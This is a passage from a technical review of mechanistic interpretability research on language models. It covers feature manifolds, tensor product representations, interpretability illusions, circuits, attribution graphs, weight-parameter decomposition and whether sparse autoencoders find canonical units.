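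They then asked whether a sparse autoencoder recovers such a shape as one object. They say it *captures* a manifold if a small fixed group of latents, no more than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, can reconstruct every point on it. Sparsity can work against this, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. Four latents, one for each end of two axes, could describe the weekday plane, but the sparsity penalty favours seven, one per day, which hide the order of the days.

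Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on one layer of Llama and, for each manifold, selected the most useful latents one at a time. Reconstruction kept improving until the group was much larger than the number of dimensions. The latents covered overlapping parts of the shape, a pattern the researchers call *dilution*. For calendar years, some latents were active on every year with the same last digit, while others encoded the decade. Inspecting one of these latents would not reveal that the years form a curve, and raising its value could push the activation off the curve.

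This changes how one should group latents. Engels and colleagues relied on latents pointing in similar directions, but two latents that cover distant parts of a curve may not. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model to which latents are on or off together:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents. A strongly negative link is as informative as a positive one, since latents for Monday and Tuesday exclude each other because they belong to the same circle. In a comparison using only three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links clearly separated the three groups, but similarity of direction did not. The method also found an unexpected manifold for the degree of measurement error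 in scientific text, but the researchers regard this kind of regrouping as a workaround until someone builds a tool that looks for manifolds directly.

### Words in roles

Neither lines nor curves explain how a network keeps "cats chase dogs" apart from "dogs chase cats". If an activation were just the sum of one vector per word, both sentences would have the same activation. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. One solution, the *tensor product representation*, gives a vector $f_i$ to each *filler*, such as "cats", and a vector $r_i$ to each *role*, such as subject. It multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, and adds up the resulting matrices:

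$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ turn the sum into an activation of the right size. As an example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

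Multiplying either matrix by the subject role's vector gives the subject's vector. The vector for "cats" is the same in both sentences, but its role determines which part of the activation holds it.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks do something similar. They trained the filler and role vectors, along with $W$ and $b$, so that the formula matched a network's activations as closely as possible, then replaced those activations with the formula's output. They report that behaviour changed little, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven language models. They examined one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could edit the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if it had read "the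 doctor helped the clever lawyer".

Representing 50,000 words in ten roles takes 50,010 vectors if a rule combines words and roles. It would take 500,000 if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" were separate features, as a defender of single directions might argue. McCoy and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a rule than this difference in number. They fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences where it was. A list of separate vectors fitted to the same sentences would have had no vector for "scientist" as subject. However, someone has to propose the fillers and roles before fitting the formula, and a good fit does not rule out other schemes that would fit as well.

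### When strength changes the meaning

Each of these proposals assumes that a stronger activation along a direction means more of the concept. Black and colleagues object that nonlinear functions break this rule. Suppose a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. The activation (0.5, 1) produces (0, 1), and doubling it produces (0, 2), which points in the same direction. Multiplying it by four produces (1, 4), which points in a different direction because the first neuron is now active. In the same way, scaling up an activation in their experiment changed the network's classification from cougar to cheetah.

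Their alternative unit is the *polytope*. Each ReLU neuron divides the space with a flat boundary and is active on only one side. The boundaries of all later neurons together cut the space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and inside each one the rest of the network is a single linear function plus a constant. A binary string recording which neurons are active identifies each polytope. A direction's meaning is stable within a polytope but may change across a boundary.

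The main advantage of this description over directions is that it is mathematically exact for ReLU networks. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which brings back the problem that dividing up the network was supposed to solve. Black and colleagues hope to group neighbouring regions, which should compute similar functions, and they still think directions are a substantial part of the explanation. Their objection matters most for steering experiments, which often push an activation far beyond its usual strength. Swapping activations between two real inputs is safer because the network produced the swapped values itself, although their combination with the other activations may be new.

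### Changing behaviour through an unused subspace

Even a swap that changes the answer as predicted can mislead. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes the signal on.

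The researcher now swaps along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third neuron. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the researcher had replaced the input. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and changes the output through the second, although normally neither carries the signal to the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

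It can easily arise in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the neurons of the ninth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to choosing between the names Mary and John. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that no preference remained on average.

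| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

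Swapping one direction in the MLP had a considerable effect, but swapping all the neurons at once slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the rest of the network doesn't use also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

The illusion also appeared when the researchers searched GPT-2 XL for directions that would make it output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. It may explain the earlier finding that editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer does not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, so the edit can work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

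### Replies and checks

Wu and colleagues deny that these cases are illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a part with no effect. They apply the test to the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects the neuron's direction.

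That calculation depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of 0.45. A swap along a direction normally requires rescaling that part to length 1, which makes the output 5, so the third neuron passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too. This network's output depends on only one direction, and any swap along that direction transfers everything. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to be informative, whereas the MLP in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions that matter.

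Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. They think that if a swap changes 4.2% of answers, the search has found nothing. A swap can roughly halve the model's preference for the right name without changing the answer, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects count, because several components often contribute to one signal and three shifts of that size together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have the stronger case on the factual experiment, because each direction came from a single pair of facts and the search may have found only a way to produce the other answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones, as Makelov and colleagues did in the experiment with names.

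The deeper disagreement is about which parts of a network are real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three neurons of the copying network makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They think it unlikely that the MLP in GPT-2 likewise contains two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel, because the same argument would imply such a pair in almost every MLP between two communicating heads. They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In GPT-2, one could remove the distinction between the two kinds of direction only by mixing MLP neurons with the residual stream, and they prefer to keep these apart because attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. Their conclusion therefore depends on treating the architecture's own components as meaningful units.

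Given this dispute, a researcher can check a result by swapping the whole component as well as the subspace, removing the part of the subspace that later layers ignore, and repeating the search with random weights. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because every signal from earlier layers at that position has to pass through it and so can't bypass the swap.

The residual stream is also harder to check because, after the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, every direction in it affects at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the 192 dimensions that three name-copying heads read, and found that 91% of the length of their DAS direction lay there, compared with about half for a random direction. They could do this only because other researchers had already identified the heads that perform the task.

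## The case for circuits and pieces of the weights

The account of name-finding heads that Makelov and colleagues relied on describes a circuit. People who study circuits want to know what a network computes, which they can't learn from a list of what it represents. Researchers found the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small, for instance, without learning whether the network could count along it. On this view, the unit of analysis should be a piece of computation that turns one activation into another.

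### Every circuit needs nodes

The nodes of the name-finding circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022, are attention heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) lists their main roles. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the second "John" and pass this information to the heads described earlier, which signal which name is repeated and copy the other one. The circuit explains more than a direction does because it includes both the parts that produce the signal and the parts that use it.

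Using heads as nodes assumes that each function is carried out within a single head. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a counterexample in a small transformer with six heads per layer. Several heads in the second layer attend to the previous token, including one that puts most of its attention there and that a researcher would naturally call the previous-token head. When they split the layer's weights into pieces, they found that a single piece of the query matrix drove this behaviour in several heads. Removing that piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had much less effect.

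A circuit can have other kinds of nodes, but it then has the problems of those nodes. Circuits of neurons, such as those of Arora and colleagues, can contain polysemantic neurons, and circuits of dictionary latents leave out whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Anthropic's 2025 *attribution graphs*, which revealed the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin, each describe one prompt. Their nodes represent the latents of a cross-layer transcoder, the input tokens, the likely output tokens and the transcoder's errors. The strength of an edge between two latents is the earlier latent's direct contribution to the later one.

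The error nodes add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed. If an MLP added (3, 1) to the residual stream and the latents account for (2.5, 0), the error node contributes (0.5, 1), so every later node has its true value. The error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because it is only a remainder and nobody knows what computation produced it. If most of an answer traces back to error nodes, the graph explains little of that answer.

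Even a graph without errors would be incomplete. Suppose a latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, and $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on the prompt. The graph then has two edges of strength 1 leading to the latent, but it does not show that the latent would be zero with either input alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw similar graphs for their own units and acknowledge that an attribution graph shows how strongly one node influenced another on one input, but isn't enough to calculate the model's output. They also warn that gradient-based attributions can understate a node's influence. An attention head that already gives almost all its attention to one token barely reacts to slight changes, so its gradient is near zero even if removing an earlier node would completely redirect its attention.

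### The smallest circuit is hard to find

A researcher who has chosen the nodes usually wants the smallest circuit that still produces the behaviour. Suppose an answer requires six signals, and five units supply them:

| Unit | Signals it supplies |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

The smallest circuit is A and B. But a search that starts with A and then B can remove both, because C, D and E still supply all six signals. The search then stops with three units, because removing any of them would lose the answer.

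Computer scientists call this the *set cover* problem. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. A network can contain such an arrangement of units, so a fast method that always found the smallest circuit would also solve set cover.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of the search for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They proved that many are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. Some less ambitious searches are tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

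These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the worst case. But they mean that a circuit found by a fast general search might not be the smallest, even if no single unit can be removed from it.

### One activation, two sets of features

Lucius Bushnaq, first author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also objects to building circuits from dictionary latents because the features a model uses need not form one dictionary for its activations. Researchers who train dictionaries usually assume that each feature is a single number, that this number can be read along a direction, and that the activation is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its number. Bushnaq points out that the last assumption does not follow from the others.

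His example is a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions. The fifty axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a direction. Some circuits read along the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Two random directions in fifty dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.14, so a parrot usually has little effect on this reading. Other circuits read the attributes. One might connect furry animals with allergies, and another might use the size direction for houses as well as animals. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, one for each animal and each attribute.

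An example with two attributes shows why one dictionary cannot give all of these features their proper values. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and "bear" (0.8, 0.6). A bear is then 1 × bear in a dictionary of animals and 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness in a dictionary of attributes. Both give (0.8, 0.6), but a dictionary with all three features at these values would give (1.6, 1.2), twice the activation.

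Halving all the values would fix the sum but make the circuits harder to interpret. A circuit that reads along the bear direction would get 0.5 from the bear latent, 0.32 from size and 0.18 from furriness, although it depends on only one variable. Using one set of features alone does not help either, because every fact about elephants has up to fifty connections in a dictionary of attributes, and the allergy circuit has up to a thousand in a dictionary of animals.

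Critics reply that the attributes are the real units in this example and that animals are just common combinations of them. The model cannot represent an elephant separately from its attributes, so they think a good dictionary should list only the attributes. Bushnaq answers that some circuits still read the elephant direction specifically, and that describing them in terms of attributes makes them very hard to recognise. One could equally call neurons the base units of every feature, but that would not make the network any easier to understand.

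The example proves that the assumption can fail, but not that it fails in trained models. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common, because a model contains many circuits and they need not all use the same set of features. If he is right, researchers should divide up the computation first and then find which directions each piece reads and writes.

### Rank-one pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues do this with *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). They write each weight matrix as

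$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors, so each piece $U_c V_c^\top$ is a matrix of rank one. Given an activation $h$, a piece measures $V_c \cdot h$ and adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the output. It therefore reads along one direction and writes along another. The remainder $\Delta$ ensures that everything adds up to $W$, and training keeps it small. Pieces from different matrices can be grouped into larger parameter components, but the researchers rarely needed to do so, because the single pieces were usually interpretable.

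Parameter decomposition can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. The standard *singular value decomposition* of the network's first matrix has at most two pieces, so they can't correspond one-to-one to the five features. An earlier form of parameter decomposition finds five pieces, one for each feature.

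There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. VPD chooses among them by finding which pieces the model needs on each input.

### Removing pieces in every combination

A second network estimates the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each piece at each token, from 0 for a piece that the model can do without to 1 for one that it needs. This second network is itself a large transformer. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model they decomposed. VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

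$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and runs the model with the masked weights. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0.2 can have any strength from 0.2 to 1. The remainder always has importance 0, so it can disappear entirely. The model's output should stay roughly the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$.

This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both might count as unimportant under the weaker test. Removing just one changes the output by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

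The strict test also excludes decompositions that memorise the data. Someone could create a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and give it importance 0 everywhere else. With only the important piece active, the output would match the model's, although the pieces would have nothing to do with how the model works. Turning some of the other pieces back on would ruin the output.

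Nobody can test every combination, so VPD tests two kinds of sample. In one, it chooses the numbers $r_c$ at random. In the other, an adversary uses gradient ascent to look for the values that change the output most. Training on random values alone produced decompositions that an adversary could break.

But an unrestricted adversary would be too strict. Suppose a network has 10,000 circuits that it isn't using on some input, and each adds noise of either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Most of the noise cancels, leaving a total of about 1. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves a total of about 50. When they evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by making the adversary use the same values for a whole batch of texts. It then can't exploit the noise in a single text and has to find faults that affect many of them.

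Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What increases it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | Making unimportant pieces removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The same on average, and preventing training from stalling early |
| Importance minimality | High total importance | Using few pieces on each input |
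| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important on many inputs | Keeping each piece simple |
| Size of the remainder | Large entries in $\Delta$ | Making the pieces add up to the original weights |

The frequency loss is needed because a single rank-one piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose such a piece has importance 1 at 500 positions in a batch, 250 for each mechanism. Splitting it in two leaves the total importance at 500, so the importance loss does not favour the split. The frequency loss multiplies each piece's total importance by $\log_2(1 + \text{total})$. This gives about 4,480 for the combined piece and 3,990 for the two separate ones together, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is.

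### Ten thousand pieces of a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. After training, 9,972 pieces were *alive*, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At an average position, 205 pieces had nonzero importance. Those 205 contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with about 28 million weights in the 24 matrices.

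The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces active. The last column gives the share of its original training the model needed to predict text equally well.

| Active pieces | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
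| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together nearly reproduce the model, but using only the few that count as important on each input loses much of its ability. This still compares well with sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues' reconstruction of a single layer did comparable damage to GPT-4, whereas VPD replaced all 24 matrices at once. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

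The decomposition failed when the adversary had more search steps. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the *KL divergence* from the original model's predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score below 11, so after 160 steps the predictions were worse than uniform guessing. The adversary can do this by changing only the remainder and the pieces that VPD does not mark as fully important.

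Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, though they don't think one should withstand every attack, because of the noise problem. They don't know how much robustness is enough. Robustness matters because they hope to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. If the pieces for one prompt disrupt the computation on another, the explanations can't simply be added together.

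Many of the pieces have clear roles. One piece of a key matrix is active on the word "it", another on line breaks, and a piece of a value matrix is active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a test where a language model had to pick out the one text that did not activate a unit, the pieces did about as well as conventionally trained transcoder latents when importances below 0.1 were ignored. Without that cutoff, the scores were much lower. Some pieces were polysemantic, including one active on female names and in scientific text.

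### Pieces compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For a given number of active units, VPD worsened predictions less than the transcoders did, whether the units counted were pieces per matrix, pieces per MLP or individual parameters.

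This comparison favoured VPD because its training minimises changes in the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to match each layer separately. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well. Some received the original model's activations as input, while others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for single-layer transcoders, which each have their own dictionary.

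| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Once the objectives matched, the best transcoders overtook VPD, doing less damage under the conditions they were trained in, but they did far more damage under other conditions. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as imitate the MLPs. VPD's pieces are less able to do this because they come from the original weights and pass through the original nonlinear functions. VPD's advantage in this experiment is therefore stability across test conditions rather than accuracy.

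VPD also does not use extra capacity to make ever narrower units. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. By contrast, the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

But VPD was less consistent between training runs. When the researchers matched each piece with its closest counterpart from a run with a different random seed, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for both the reading and writing directions. Single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Transcoders trained on the final output did no better than VPD, so the training objective may account for much of the difference.

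### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

Which weight pieces make up a circuit also depends on what counts as a successful explanation. After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for a small set of pieces that still predicted "her" with everything else removed. They then repeated the search, requiring the prediction to also survive random and adversarial changes to the other pieces.

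The first search found only six pieces, in two readable pathways. One carries information about female gender from "princess" to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. With these six pieces alone, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model did. When an adversary could bring back other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

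The second search kept 150 pieces, including almost all of the six. The probability under attack was now 0.443, still below the original 0.586. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that would produce something else. Bushnaq and colleagues think that the same problem probably affects many published circuits, because researchers often find them by removing everything else in one fixed way.

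The smaller circuit correctly identifies where the information about gender comes from. When the researchers removed its last piece on that pathway from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his". The circuit also worked with "lady" in place of "princess". But someone who treated it as the whole mechanism would badly misjudge what happens when other parts of the model change. The larger circuit is a better guide to that, though the researchers traced only its main pathways and did not try to understand all 150 pieces.

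The same study edited the model by changing a single piece, which was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers changed the piece's writing direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. A small conventional adjustment trained on 947 examples worked better, even though the researchers had picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated pieces.

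### Smaller targets and larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a *targeted* method that covers only the inputs a researcher cares about. Running the original method on a narrow set of texts would leave the pieces undefined in directions those texts never use, so removing a piece could have unpredictable effects on other texts. The targeted method therefore trains on two streams of text. On the target texts, a small number of pieces must reproduce the model's output, even when an adversary removes the remainder of the weights. On general text, the remainder stays fully active and computes whatever the pieces do not cover.

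They applied this to CSS, the language that describes how web pages look, in the same four-layer model. It took about 7% of the full decomposition's computation and found 1,638 pieces rather than 9,972. A model made of these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on other kinds of text. On English, it tended to predict "the" over and over.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also edited a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the token tables. They targeted two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". After they swapped the writing directions of two pairs of pieces, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The method had not been trained to allow such swaps, so this is good evidence that the pieces take part in the original computation. However, short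 memorised phrases are an easy target, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that editing a model's knowledge of the world will be harder.

The targeted method also merges pieces, because two mechanisms that are always active together on the target texts can look like one. It found 77 pieces for the two Python lines in the four-layer model, whereas the full decomposition used 1,708 on the same inputs. The method may also miss backup mechanisms, because a few pieces can reproduce the output while their duplicates stay in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition. Missing these backups would be a serious problem for anyone trying to erase every copy of a fact.

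Cao and colleagues reached larger models by relaxing the requirements. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which, Qwen-3-8B, has about 8 billion weights. Their method learns a sparse dictionary for the residual stream and pairs each latent with one rank-one piece of the matrix, which is active only when the latent is. Training compares the pieces' combined output with that of the original matrix, so the training signal does not have to pass through the rest of the model. They also recovered the main functions in GPT-2 small's name-finding circuit, with pieces of heads as the nodes.

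On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a language model picked out the odd text 62% of the time for Cao and colleagues' pieces and 20% for VPD's, the rate expected from guessing. This comparison may understate what VPD can do, because VPD's developers did not run it and their method needs careful tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues also left out the adversarial test because they found it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their pieces are easier to read but lack VPD's main safeguard against explanations that work only when everything else is removed. By their definition, a transcoder is also a kind of parameter decomposition, which makes the boundary between these two units less clear.

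According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, the four-layer model is still the largest language model that anyone has fully decomposed this way. They estimate that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle the leading models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 24,000 times as many weights as the four-layer model. Nobody knows the correct decomposition of such a large model, so researchers could not check their results against it.

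## Is there one correct set of units?

Researchers can check a decomposition against the correct one only if one exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units *canonical* if every sound method would arrive at it (unique), it leaves out nothing the network uses (complete), and none of its units divides into smaller meaningful ones (atomic). The neurons of an MLP are unique and complete, but the polysemantic ones are not atomic.

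If a canonical set of units exists, researchers can hope to discover it. One laboratory could then list a model's features and check each for danger, and another could repeat the check. If none exists, a claim such as "this model has no feature for deception" holds only relative to a particular dictionary, and two laboratories could disagree without either being wrong. Experiments on single units, such as the latent for errors in code, would still be valid, but researchers would have to choose their units for a purpose and report their choice.

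### What larger dictionaries add

The first sign that there might not be one correct set of units was *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent of a small dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

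Splitting could just mean that larger dictionaries describe the same information in finer detail. To test this, Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. In a procedure they call *stitching*, they added a latent from one SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already had that information, and adding the latent counted it twice. Latents whose directions had a cosine below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE usually lowered the error.

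In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the smallest SAE. One of them was active on "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest directions in the smallest SAE was only about 0.3. The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete. Larger SAEs in the series were also incomplete, and the error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled latents in the smaller ones. Some resembled several at once, and these looked like combinations of features rather than finer divisions of one feature.

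### Why sparsity rewards combinations

The earlier example of coloured shapes shows how such combinations can arise. If the three colours and three shapes lie along perpendicular unit vectors, a blue square is $c + s$, where $c$ is the direction for blue and $s$ the direction for square. The two dictionaries then compare as follows:

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What each latent represents | One colour or one shape | One coloured shape |
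| Latents active on a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Their values | 1 and 1 | √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The nine-latent dictionary has the lower training loss, although the network has only six features. Training a TopK dictionary favors a similar solution, as it does with absorption.

A dictionary can't keep adding latents for more specific combinations of attributes indefinitely. Ten attributes with ten possible values each need 100 latents if the dictionary represents each value separately, and ten billion if it represents every combination. A real dictionary will probably have latents only for common combinations, and which ones it includes will depend on its size and training text, so no dictionary size is the natural one. Bushnaq and colleagues claim that their weight pieces avoid this problem, because the number in use hardly changed when more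 were available.

If the latents of a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to split them into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split the direction for "Einstein" into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the one for "Android" into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of these parts, a language model chose the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

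However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Besides scientist, Germany and fame, the "Einstein" direction could contain something specific to Einstein that the meta-SAE missed. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. Still, their results are evidence against the hope that SAEs will converge on such units just by getting larger.

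### Different seeds, different latents

One can also test uniqueness by training the same SAE twice from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

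When SAEs were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no close match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent it was paired with responded to fragments of words, and their cosine similarity was 0.10. A single training run therefore misses features that another would find.

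Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the many local minima of the training loss. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Overlap was higher for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small sparsity-penalty SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared.

Two runs can learn different individual latents that still occupy the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones each contributed little and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but as a group they lay in subspaces that did reappear. For example, two runs might learn different directions within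 the plane that represents the days of the week. The plane would then be a better candidate for a canonical unit than any of the latents in it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Explanations of what a network computes can also fail to be unique. Consider a network with two binary inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

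$h_1$ equals the number of inputs that are on, which is 0, 1 or 2. One researcher could treat 1 and 2 alike and read $h_1$ as "at least one input is on". Another could read it as already containing the answer, because it equals 1 exactly when one input is on. Both readings fit every activation the network produces.

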